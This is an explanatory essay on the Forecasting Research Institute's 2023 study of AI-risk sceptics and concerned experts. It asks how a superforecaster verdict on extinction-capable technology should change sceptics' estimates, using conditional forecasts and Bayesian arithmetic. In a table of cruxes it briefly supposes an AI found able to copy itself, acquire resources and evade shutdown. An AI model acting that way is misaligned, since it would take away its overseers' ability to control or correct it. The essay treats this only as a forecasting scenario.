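# Whether expert forecasts of a catastrophic technology should change sceptics' views on existential risk

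## Who are the sceptics, who are the forecasters, and what is being forecast?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Researchers who study the possibility usually consider nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, and some have tried to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. The philosopher Toby Ord published a table of personal estimates in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict the future, collected estimates from roughly two hundred specialists and skilled forecasters. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed FRI's research director about the exercise in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

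The estimates lay far apart, especially for AI, so in the spring of 2023 FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to argue for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. FRI called half of the participants "concerned" and the other half sceptics. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

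Many of the sceptics think that killing every human is very hard and that society is resilient, meaning that it can prevent, contain, survive and recover from disasters. If forecasters they respect and specialists in the relevant fields came to agree that a technology able to kill everyone will exist this century, should the sceptics raise their estimates of existential risk, and by how much?

Each of these percentages is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. If someone with well-judged credences rates a great many claims at 10%, about one in ten of them will come true. Numbers are useful because words can be vague. Rodriguez remarked to Karger that a person who calls AI risk "high" might mean 2% or 40%. But using numbers well takes practice. Karger recalled having no clear sense, as a beginner, of whether 5% and 10% were very different, and most of the sceptics' credences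 are far below 5%.

FRI's definition of existential catastrophe is also very strict. Short of extinction, an outcome counts only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. A plague that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would leave about 80 million alive, and it would not count if their descendants rebuilt. Someone can therefore give existential catastrophe a low probability and mass death a higher one. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, ten times the median for existential catastrophe.

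### Existence and use

The claim that a technology able to kill everyone will exist by some date is different from the claim that humanity will go extinct. A weapon can go decades without being used in war. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but no state has exploded one in war since that year.

FRI asked its participants whether a panel of top superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) would say in 2030 that there was a more than 90% chance that "a technology with the capability of causing human extinction" would exist by 2100. The question is only about whether the technology would exist. It leaves out who would control it, whether anyone would want to use it, how likely an accident would be and what defences people would have by then. It also doesn't mention AI, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the technology could be AI-related or biological. Here,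 "extinction-capable technology" means a technology that could kill every human if it were used or went wrong, whether or not it ever does.

Anyone who expects such a technology to wipe out humanity by 2100 must expect it to exist by then. But a person can consistently assign a 95% probability to its existence and 0.1% to extinction, though they would then need to explain what would keep the technology from causing extinction.

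"Capability" is ambiguous, too. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader argued that no existentially deadly technology has existed so far, because even nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would "likely leave survivors". Someone with a looser standard might count today's nuclear arsenals, because they could conceivably kill everyone if enough went wrong. By that standard, the superforecasters' conclusion would add nothing new. It matters only under the strict standard, by which the technology would be unprecedented.

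The sceptics differ on whether a catastrophic technology is coming. In the study, both camps put the chance of "powerful AI" arriving by 2100 at about 90%, but they still disagreed enormously about the danger. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and such an AI need not be able to kill everyone. One sceptic, whom FRI calls Blake, thought that people could "probably" build an AI able to create extinction-level technology at some point, but "probably not" within the next 77 years. A confident forecast that the technology will exist by 2100 would contradict Blake, but not a sceptic who already expects it and doubts only that it would kill everyone.

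### Superforecasters and domain experts

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the organisers of the 2022 tournament, credited experts and superforecasters with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", and these claims do differ in kind.

Superforecasters are people who did very well in forecasting tournaments over a year or two. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs FRI with Karger and Josh Rosenberg, identified them when volunteers predicted such things as the winner of a foreign election, the price of gold or whether protests would break out in some country. They need no special knowledge of the subject. Karger, who is one of them, credits a lot of practice, following the news closely and being a fan of baseball, where rare events do happen. Superforecasters' record mostly covers questions that resolve (get a definite answer) within about two years, and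 Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

A domain expert is a specialist in the field a forecast is about. FRI's experts in 2022 included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people at think tanks who work on existential risk in general. They count as experts because of what they know and because peers and employers vouch for it, but usually nobody has scored their predictions. They may well understand things a generalist would miss, such as how hard some step in making a pathogen is. Karger allowed that superforecasters may not know enough about the topic, and that experts may be biased towards overestimating the risks.

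In the 2023 study, "sceptic" and "concerned" describe participants' views, which largely but not entirely match the split between superforecasters and domain experts. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned were domain experts. But the other two sceptics were also domain experts, and several of the concerned had strong public records of short-run forecasting. FRI picked both groups for their views. It found many of the concerned through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, so their median forecast can't be taken as the view of AI researchers at large.

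### What the sceptics believe

Sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as more resilient to catastrophe, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter article from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that broadcast Karger's interview. The participants, identified by aliases that FRI gave them, put it more concretely.

The sceptics expect the world to change slowly. "Technology development and deployment require time and iteration," wrote Ash. Others pointed out that old technology stays in use long after people have predicted its disappearance, and that an AI able to do most mental work might still lack the physical reach to do much damage. For some, their scepticism depends heavily on the date. James said that the risk would look "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

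They also think that many things would have to go wrong. Flint argued that extinction would require a long chain of events, each bringing "some of the worst possible outcomes". If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is about 3%. That chance is much higher if the steps tend to go wrong together. Teshi, one of the concerned, described reasoning in the opposite direction, with a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

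Killing everybody would also be difficult. "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard," James wrote. People live on remote islands and in deserts as well as in cities, so an attack or disease that devastated the cities would still have to reach everyone else. Flint described humans as "resilient and diverse in locations and conditions" and doubted that anything short of a relentless effort would kill them all.

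Finally, the sceptics expect people to fight back. As Kim put it, "Humans will react to growing potential threat." Hank expected that an AI which caused increasing harm would provoke attempts to shut it down, and James thought that AI experts underrate very good but imperfect guardrails. All this assumes that people notice the danger while they can still act. That would be easier if the threat grew over decades than if it arrived in a week, so the sceptics' confidence in society's response depends partly on their belief that change will be slow.

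This outlook is not limited to AI. Karger guessed that a future study might find a similar division over the Cold War, with the concerned more inclined than the sceptics to think that the world came close to nuclear catastrophe. Some of the sceptics' other arguments have little to do with resilience. Several saw no strong reason for an AI to want humans dead, and Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. News of a lethal technology would affect that doubt only indirectly.

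The sceptics doubt that existential catastrophe by 2100 is highly probable, but many of them still take the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote Gus. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when using it for the other camp, because Blake felt risk-concerned too. Another sceptic called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with a median of 40% among the concerned.

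The sceptics also disagree with each other about the size of the risk. FRI recruited people who had put the chance of AI-caused *extinction* below 1% in the 2022 tournament, but their initial credences in AI-caused existential catastrophe ranged from 3% down to one in a billion. The same news could mean very different things to a sceptic at 1%, who already accepts that every barrier to catastrophe might fail, and to one at one in a billion, who is almost certain that some barrier will hold.

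### Why a superforecaster verdict would be awkward

Most of the sceptics in the study are superforecasters, and as a group the sceptics said they would learn more from superforecasters changing their minds than from AI safety researchers doing so. Karger saw this as a basic difference in whose beliefs people respect. So if a panel of superforecasters predicted that a technology capable of causing extinction was very likely to arrive, the forecast would come from the people sceptics find hardest to dismiss. Agreement from domain experts would add technical knowledge that a panel of generalists might lack.

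The sceptics also believe that killing everyone is hard. Karger's interpretation is that they currently see no easy way for an event as large as human extinction to happen, and would worry more about AI if they became confident that there was one. Their trust in the forecasters gives them a reason to accept the verdict, but their belief in human resilience gives them a reason to doubt it, or at least to doubt that it matters much.

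A sceptic may accept that the technology is coming and still think that nobody will use it, that defences will stop it, or that some people will survive it. But human resilience would then be harder to rely on. If the reader who commented on FRI's summary is right, humanity has never faced a technology that could kill everyone, so its record of survival comes entirely from a world without one.

The sceptics should perhaps raise their credence in an existential catastrophe by a lot. If it was low mainly because there was no means of killing everyone, a trustworthy forecast that the means will exist removes most of the reason for keeping it low, and a credence of 0.1% starts to look hard to defend.

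Sceptics might instead change their estimates only a little. For the technology to cause an existential catastrophe, it must not only exist, but somebody must also use it or lose control of it, the defences must fail, and every group of survivors must fail to recover. These later steps may always have accounted for most of the improbability. A sceptic could then double or triple a very small estimate of the risk and still consider the risk very small.

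Sceptics might be right not to change their views at all. Those who already expected the technology would learn nothing new from the forecast, and those who think nobody can predict events decades ahead could set it aside, however good the forecasters' record on elections and the price of gold. The superforecasters on the panel might also still give extinction itself a tiny probability, in which case a sceptic who trusts their judgement would have as much reason to adopt that estimate as their forecast of the technology.

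## What did sceptics say would change their minds?

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration between the two camps, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in March 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

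Most participants changed their estimates during the study, but neither camp moved far towards the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, but three of those six put it down to the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. One sceptic did double a tiny estimate because most other people's were higher, and gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason. (The lowest starting estimate, one in a billion, turned out to be a typing error.)

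Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both camps could list the other side's best arguments fairly accurately.

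The study produced a list of possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change how likely someone thinks the larger disputed claim is. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, to avoid waiting until 2100 for answers. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each. It also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions, some of which repeated a flash question.

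For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was. They also gave a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if the event occurs. FRI used their other answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't occur, instead of asking for it directly. This works because a person's overall estimate has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each case is.

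One sceptic's expectations conflicted with this rule during the study. On a call, the participant guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Afterwards, they reflected, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," and multiplied it by ten.

The rule especially constrains people with very low estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%. If they gave the event a 20% chance, their overall estimate would have to be at least 0.2%, twice what they said. FRI discarded 13 of 647 sets of answers because they broke the rule or implied something absurd, such as certain doom if some minor event didn't happen.

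### A verdict on lethal technology

FRI's question "Progress in lethal technologies" will resolve "yes" in 2030 only if the 20 most accurate superforecasters give a median probability of at least 90% that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100.

The median sceptic thought the panel was 20% likely to reach this verdict. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe would be 0.75% if it did and 0.19% if it didn't, a difference of about four times. Even after the verdict, most of them would still put the risk below 1% or close to it. The concerned participants thought the verdict 40% likely, and their median estimate was 25% either way.

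The 0.75% and the 0.12% at which the sceptics ended the study are medians for different people, so comparing them doesn't show that the verdict would multiply the sceptics' estimates by six. FRI counted answers from only seven of the eleven sceptics on this question. Five of the seven would become more worried if the panel gave its verdict, two wouldn't change their estimates, and none would become less worried. So none of the seven can have started with an estimate lower than the one they would hold if the panel didn't give its verdict. The median of those no-verdict estimates is 0.19%, so the seven must have started with a median of at least 0.19%, which makes them less sceptical than the group as a whole.

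FRI published no reasons for these ten-minute answers, but the sceptics' other comments suggest some. Gus wanted to see "a credible method of causing extinction - not a catastrophe but extinction", and didn't think nuclear war or pathogens were one. Pascal, one of the concerned, asked Flint whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. "It would sway me I agree," Flint replied. Claire, another sceptic, compared AI and humanity to people and ants. She said people mostly leave ants alone, and getting rid of them all would take a lot of resources, but if it took that few, "maybe we do take them out". These sceptics' argument rested partly on the difficulty of killing everyone, and they could imagine giving up that part.

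The 0.75% covers only catastrophes that AI causes, though, while the panel's verdict could be about any technology. FRI defines "causes" broadly, counting any catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022. Blake pointed out that this would probably include a lethal virus that "bad actors" created with AI. The definition excludes pathogens that people designed without AI. A sceptic who took the verdict to be about biology might therefore raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from all causes by more than their estimate for AI, but FRI didn't ask about all causes.

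Most participants also seem to have treated each event as a sign of the state of the world in 2030. A sceptic who imagines the 20 best superforecasters forecasting 90% will also imagine whatever convinced them, perhaps a frightening laboratory result. The 0.75% is an estimate for that whole situation, so it doesn't measure how much the sceptic would defer to the same panel if it reached the same verdict with no new evidence.

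The table compares the lethal-technology question with five others. The figures are group medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, and "risk" means the estimated chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
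|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Top 20 superforecasters expect an extinction-capable technology | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| An AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 2% | 20% | 21% |
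| AI causes a major disaster, then a bigger one within three years | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32% |

Several of these events would alarm the sceptics more than a verdict on lethal technology. If METR found those abilities in an AI, Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%. Kim called an AI that spreads like a virus "an incredibly scary thing". FRI thinks that demonstrations would sway the sceptics, although theoretical arguments don't. A panel's forecast falls between the two, because it isn't a demonstration but comes from people who also tend to distrust theory. The sceptics thought such a forecast might well happen, unlike most of the alarming events.

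### How much the answer is worth

A question is a poor crux for someone who is almost sure of the answer, even if the opposite answer would completely change their mind. FRI therefore ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of the larger claim.

The measure rests on the logarithmic score, a way of marking forecasts by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose that someone's estimate is *q* now and will be *p* once they know the answer. If *p* is the better estimate, then moving from *q* to *p* improves their expected score by

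*p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average of the divergences for a "yes" and a "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Logarithms to base 10 reproduce the figures in FRI's examples. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

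Here is the sum for an imaginary sceptic who holds all the sceptics' medians on the lethal-technology question.

1. Their overall estimate is 20% × 0.75% + 80% × 0.19%, or about 0.30%.
2. If the panel gives its verdict, they go from 0.30% to 0.75%, and the formula gives about 0.00102.
3. If it doesn't, they go from 0.30% to 0.19%, and the formula gives about 0.00010.
4. The weighted average is about 0.00029.

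The most this person could learn is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Knowing that for certain would be worth about 0.0089 to them, and the superforecasters' verdict is worth about 3% of that.

FRI reports much lower figures for the real sceptics, with a median value of 0.0000072 and a median share of the maximum of 0.45%. These are compatible with the imaginary sceptic's figures because each median can come from a different person. The median value belongs to the fourth of the seven sceptics when they are ranked by how much they would learn. Two would learn nothing, so the fourth would learn the second-least of the five who would learn anything. A different sceptic may be fourth when the seven are ranked by their estimate after a "yes" or by share of the maximum. The imaginary sceptic combines the middle answers of several people and needn't resemble any of them.

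The sceptics' estimates also differ by factors of thousands, so the raw values are hard to compare. For someone whose estimate is one in a million, even the oracle would have a value of less than 0.0000072.

The lethal-technology question had the second-highest median value among the sceptics' cruxes for 2030. "Supers changing minds" ranked first, with a median value of 0.00016 and a median share of 1.15%. When the cruxes are ranked by share of the maximum instead, lethal technology (0.45%) also falls behind the METR question (0.90%).

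These percentages are small, but no question due to resolve by 2030 had a much higher share for either group as a whole. The concerned group's most informative one had a median share of 2.43%. When FRI instead took each sceptic's own most informative question, the median share was 9.5%. People can learn only a limited amount about the following seventy years from one event before 2030.

The sceptics may also be underestimating how much they will learn. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated each question's value to the sceptics, using the sceptics' own conditional forecasts but the concerned group's probability for each event. The median value of the verdict on lethal technology rises about fivefold, to 0.000038, but other questions gain more, so it falls from second place to fourth.

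### Why the two camps would still disagree

A question can be informative to one side without reducing the disagreement between the two. FRI therefore measured what it calls value of discrimination, which is how much less two people can expect to disagree once they know the answer. It calculated this for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Where a pair differed over how likely the event in the question was, FRI used a compromise between their two probabilities.

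For the lethal-technology question the median result was zero.

The imaginary sceptic shows why. They are at 0.30% and a typical concerned participant is at 25%, a gap of 24.70 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 24.25 points if the panel gives its verdict and grows to 24.81 if it doesn't. The sceptic gives these outcomes probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the average gap is still 24.70 points. This is because a consistent person's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so they can't expect to get closer to someone who isn't going to move. Using the concerned group's 40% probability of a verdict instead makes the expected gap about a tenth of a point smaller. FRI measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the imaginary pair would end up about 1% further apart.

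Of the eight concerned people whose answers FRI counted, four wouldn't change their views at all, three would become more worried and one would become less worried. The four were probably unmoved because they already assumed that the means of killing everyone would exist. Riley, for instance, expected that a very advanced civilisation that didn't care about the consequences could cause extinction with few resources. The concerned group worried more about whether anyone would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and news of a lethal technology does little to settle that. Four of their five most informative questions for 2030 were about alignment or about AI systems showing signs of misbehaviour.

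The METR question was the best at reducing disagreement. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it came first for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the question about lethal technology came first for four. FRI illustrates the METR result with Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, who could expect the answer to narrow their gap by about 5%. Blake would hardly move either way, but Yael would fall to 19.4% if METR found nothing. Most of the convergence that FRI could find came from concerned participants becoming less worried after some years in which a danger failed to appear.

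### Whose change of mind counts

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The most informative question for the sceptics, who were much like the superforecasters, was FRI's question about whether that median would be at least 5% in a new survey of the same people in 2030. The sceptics gave this only a 5% chance, but their median estimate of the extinction risk would be 1.00% if it happened and 0.02% if it didn't, a fiftyfold difference.

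Even so, the median sceptic expected to put the risk at only 1.00% if at least half of all the superforecasters in the tournament came to believe it was 5% or more. These sceptics would treat their peers' alarm as strong evidence, but they started out below the typical superforecaster and apparently expected to stay there.

The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was also about its own side. The question was whether at least three of five AI alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe had halved. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if they did and would be 32% if they did not.

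Six or seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their views if the researchers had changed theirs (the report's text and one of its tables give different counts). Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If they couldn't convince Gus now, Gus saw no clear reason to follow them when they changed their minds, though it would depend on why they had done so.

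The sceptics' indifference has some logic, since people who have already dismissed these researchers' reasons for worrying don't need their reassurance. The concerned group would give some weight to the other side's authorities, though much less than to its own. Its median would be 28% if the superforecasters became worried and 17% if they didn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple loyalty. They think participants mostly took a change of mind as a sign that something had happened by 2030 to justify it. Participants could assume that people whose reasoning they trust had probably seen something that would worry them too, whereas people whose reasoning they distrust might have become worried for a poor reason. On this view, the sceptics would be responding to evidence they expect the superforecasters to have, and might be less impressed by a panel that changed its mind for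 no visible reason.

The result on alignment researchers also shows less than it seems to about the sceptics' attitude to domain experts. FRI asked only what would happen if the researchers became *less* worried, and an estimate of 0.1% has little room to fall. It didn't ask how the sceptics would react if experts who had been relaxed about AI became alarmed. It also didn't ask about biosecurity specialists, or about superforecasters and domain experts reaching the same conclusion. At least one sceptic did respond to an individual's opinion, raising part of their estimate after talking to someone and learning that a person whose name FRI removed was more worried than the sceptic had expected.

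### What 22 people and ten minutes can show

Every figure for the lethal-technology question comes from fifteen people, seven sceptics and eight concerned, who each spent about ten minutes on it. Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much the rankings depended on who took part. They drew new groups of eleven at random from the original eleven, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and ranked the questions again for each group.

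Among the sceptics, the result for "Supers changing minds" was fairly robust, and the question ranked above any given other question in about 75% of the redrawn groups. Differences among many of the sceptics' other questions were mostly noise. The concerned group's apparent indifference to the question about lethal technology also looks fragile. That question ranked near the bottom of their list, but in the redrawn groups it did about as well as many others. Four of the eight participants would change their views and four wouldn't, so replacing a single participant could shift the median away from zero.

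Redrawing the groups doesn't test whether people would give the same answer after more thought. FRI has some evidence on this because it asked about escalating AI disasters twice. The sceptics' median estimate if the disasters happened was 0.32% in the ten-minute version and 1.30% in the one-hour version, four times as high. The concerned group's median fell from 37% to 17%, so an event that had raised their concern in the short version lowered it in the long one. Slightly different sets of people answered the two versions, which may account for some of the change. But the sceptics' 0.75% for lethal technology is also a ten-minute answer, and a fourfold shift would take it up to 3% or down to about 0.2%.

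FRI had to discard four sets of answers to "Supers changing minds", more than for any other question. It is easy to give inconsistent answers to it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% might say that there is a 5% chance of the superforecasters reaching 5%, and that the sceptic would then agree with them. But that implies an overall estimate of at least 0.25% (5% of 5%).

People don't always know what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much. But after governments began paying attention to AI during the study, a few of these participants lowered their estimates substantially. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of that attention. The sceptics were also predicting their own reactions, in their case to a verdict they thought had only a one-in-five chance of arriving.

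## How far should such a forecast move a sceptic, by the arithmetic?

The sceptics were guessing how they would react to the panel's verdict. How they should react depends on why they think the risk is so low, and two people with the same estimate may have different reasons for it.

To cause human extinction, a technology must first exist and must then kill everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is therefore the product of two factors:

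*P*(extinction) = *P*(technology exists) × *P*(extinction, given that it exists).

This leaves aside other routes to catastrophe, such as an asteroid. The second factor covers everything after the technology arrives. The panel forecast only the first factor, while someone who trusts in human resilience may mainly doubt the second.

### Two sceptics at 0.1%

Suppose two sceptics, Laura and Martin, both put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. Laura thinks the technology probably won't exist by then. Martin thinks it probably will, but that humanity will almost certainly survive it. Both then accept the panel's figure of 90% for the technology and change nothing else.

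| | Laura | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Technology exists by 2100 | 20% | 80% |
| Extinction, if it exists | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| Extinction, before the verdict | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extinction, after adopting the panel's 90% | 0.45% | 0.1125% |

Laura's estimate is now four and a half times what it was, while Martin's has hardly changed. Even proof that the technology will exist would raise Laura's estimate only to 0.5% and Martin's to 0.125%, because the probability that it will exist can't go above 100%. The more someone already expected the technology, the less a forecast that it is coming can raise their estimate.

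Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong the verdict would have to be to move them this far. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

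Laura's odds on the technology go from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1, so she must think the verdict is 36 times as likely if the technology is coming as it would be if it weren't. Martin's go from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.25. If they gave the verdict equal weight, they wouldn't both end up at 90%. With a ratio of 36, Martin would be 99.3% sure the technology is coming, though he would still put extinction at only 0.124%. With a ratio of 2.25, Laura would put the technology at 36% and extinction at 0.18%. The right ratio depends on how accurate the panel is and on what the sceptic knows that the panel doesn't.

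Laura's ratio also shrinks, from 36 for the technology to about 4.5 for extinction. She thinks people survive in nearly all the futures where the technology exists, and the panel would give its verdict in those futures too.

### Where the real sceptics' doubts lie

Not all the participants in the 2023 study fit neatly into one of these types. Hank sounds like Laura. He thought that people already had the means to kill 60% of humanity, but that killing everyone would take science-fiction weapons that don't exist yet. Gus's view is closer to Martin's. He accepted that someone could come up with new ways to cause extinction, but thought "the ability to execute those ideas" was equally important and perhaps more uncertain.

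Blake's view was harder to classify. On a video call that Rosenberg and colleagues transcribed, a moderator asked whether Blake doubted that such a powerful AI would arrive in time, or that it would manage to kill everyone so soon. Blake didn't rule out either, and later said it was a mix: "I'd have to consider where one ended and the other began." Blake wasn't sure that existing safeguards were good enough, or that people would invent better ones in time. Wesley, the concerned participant on the call, was baffled that anyone could believe all this and still put the risk at one in a thousand.

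The two factors make Wesley's complaint more precise. Moderate doubts about both don't produce a tiny risk. If the technology is 30% likely and would cause extinction 10% of the time, the risk is 3%. A sceptic who accepts the 30% but puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% has to believe that humanity would survive the technology about 299 times out of 300.

The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for many futures that nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those futures should turn out well. It's a good question for anyone in Blake's position, because ignorance about the future isn't by itself a reason to expect survival. Blake did have other reasons, including the diversity of human societies and bodies, and the short time left before 2100.

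If the technology is "powerful AI", the sceptics as a group resemble Martin. Both camps thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Dividing each camp's final median risk by its median for powerful AI gives a second factor of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, so they disagree almost entirely about what would happen after it arrives. But a sceptic who expects powerful AI may still doubt, as Laura does, that it will lead to anything capable of causing extinction.

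### When the second factor should rise too

Laura might also learn the panel's reasons for its forecast, and those could change her mind about how dangerous the technology would be once it existed. Suppose she then raises the second factor from 0.5% to 2%. Her estimate of the probability of extinction becomes 90% × 2%, or 1.8%, which is 18 times her original estimate and four times the estimate she reached by adopting the forecast alone.

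Whether Laura should do this depends on what convinced the panel. The panel may have seen a demonstration that the technology would need only "the equivalent of a small lab", as Riley expected. If the evidence for that was good, she would have to worry about many more people being able to use the technology or lose control of it. But the panel might have reasoned only that seventy years is a long time and that weapons tend to improve, which would give her very little evidence about whether anyone would use this one.

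The arrival date also matters. If the technology had a constant 0.01% chance a year of killing everyone, the second factor would be about 0.65% if it arrived in 2035, with 65 years left before 2100, and 0.05% if it arrived in 2095, with five years left. FRI's question doesn't cover how soon the technology will arrive, but 20 forecasters who are already confident in 2030 may well expect it soon. An early date would especially worry sceptics such as James, who thought it would take time to develop a superintelligent AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and then "a long time to try to kill all the humans".

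Other discoveries would leave the second factor unchanged or even lower it. For instance, the panel might define "capability" more loosely than Laura did when she gave it 20%, so she would have to redo her calculation with the panel's definition. She may have thought all along that a capability in this looser sense was 90% likely. Her overall estimate of 0.1% would then require a second factor of 0.11%, and the panel's verdict would give her no reason to change that estimate.

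Kim, a sceptic, had a different reason to doubt that more capability means more danger. Kim argued that a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate humans, so the systems most likely to succeed would be the least likely to try. Ike similarly asked why an AI that could kill most of humanity would see the survivors as a threat. Pascal, on the concerned side, had been trying to vary the AI's abilities while holding its intentions fixed, and realised that the sceptics didn't think the two were independent. If Kim is right, proof that an AI has lethal power could raise the first factor and lower the second. The argument is weaker if the AI would kill people as a side effect of doing something else, and it doesn't apply to a person who wants to kill with the technology.

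Laura may not have a definite number for the second factor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and argues that probability isn't always the best tool for it. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six.

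Suppose Laura can only place the second factor between 0.05% and 2%. Before the verdict, her estimate of extinction runs from 0.01% to 0.4%. If she adopts the panel's 90%, it runs from 0.045% to 1.8%. Both ends rise, but the top is still forty times the bottom, and no forecast about whether the technology will exist can reduce that ratio.

### What the sceptics' own numbers imply

The sceptics' median estimates were 0.75% if the panel gave its verdict and 0.19% if it didn't. FRI didn't ask how likely they thought the technology itself was, so there is no direct way to tell which factor they had in mind. But it is possible to work out what they would have to believe if it were only the first. (This assumes that one person held both medians, and that any AI-caused catastrophe would come through an extinction-capable technology.)

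Suppose such a person adopts the panel's 90% after a "yes". Their second factor must then be about 0.83% to give a risk of 0.75%. With the same second factor, a "no" would have to leave the probability of the technology at only about 23% to give a risk of 0.19%.

That is a strong reaction to a "no", because the panel would fail FRI's test even if its median were 85%. Someone who thinks the technology unlikely could perhaps react that way, because they might expect a panel that fell short of 90% to usually fall far short. But if a sceptic still gave the technology a 60% probability after a "no", the first factor would explain only a 1.5-fold difference. The second would then have to be about 2.6 times as high after a "yes" as after a "no", which means the sceptic would be treating the verdict partly as evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

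Bayes' rule also shows how strongly the verdict would count as evidence of catastrophe. Someone whose forecasts all matched the sceptics' medians would start with a 0.30% probability of catastrophe, or odds of about 1 to 330. A "yes" would raise this to 0.75%, or about 1 to 132, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. They would expect the panel to say "yes" in about half of the futures in which AI causes an existential catastrophe, and in about a fifth of the others.

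By the same calculation, the ratio is about 9 for METR finding dangerous abilities in an AI, and about 15 for the median superforecaster putting AI risk at 5% or more. The superforecasters' estimate would be much stronger evidence than the verdict on lethal technology because it covers both factors at once. A sceptic can't accept it and still assume that humanity would almost certainly survive.

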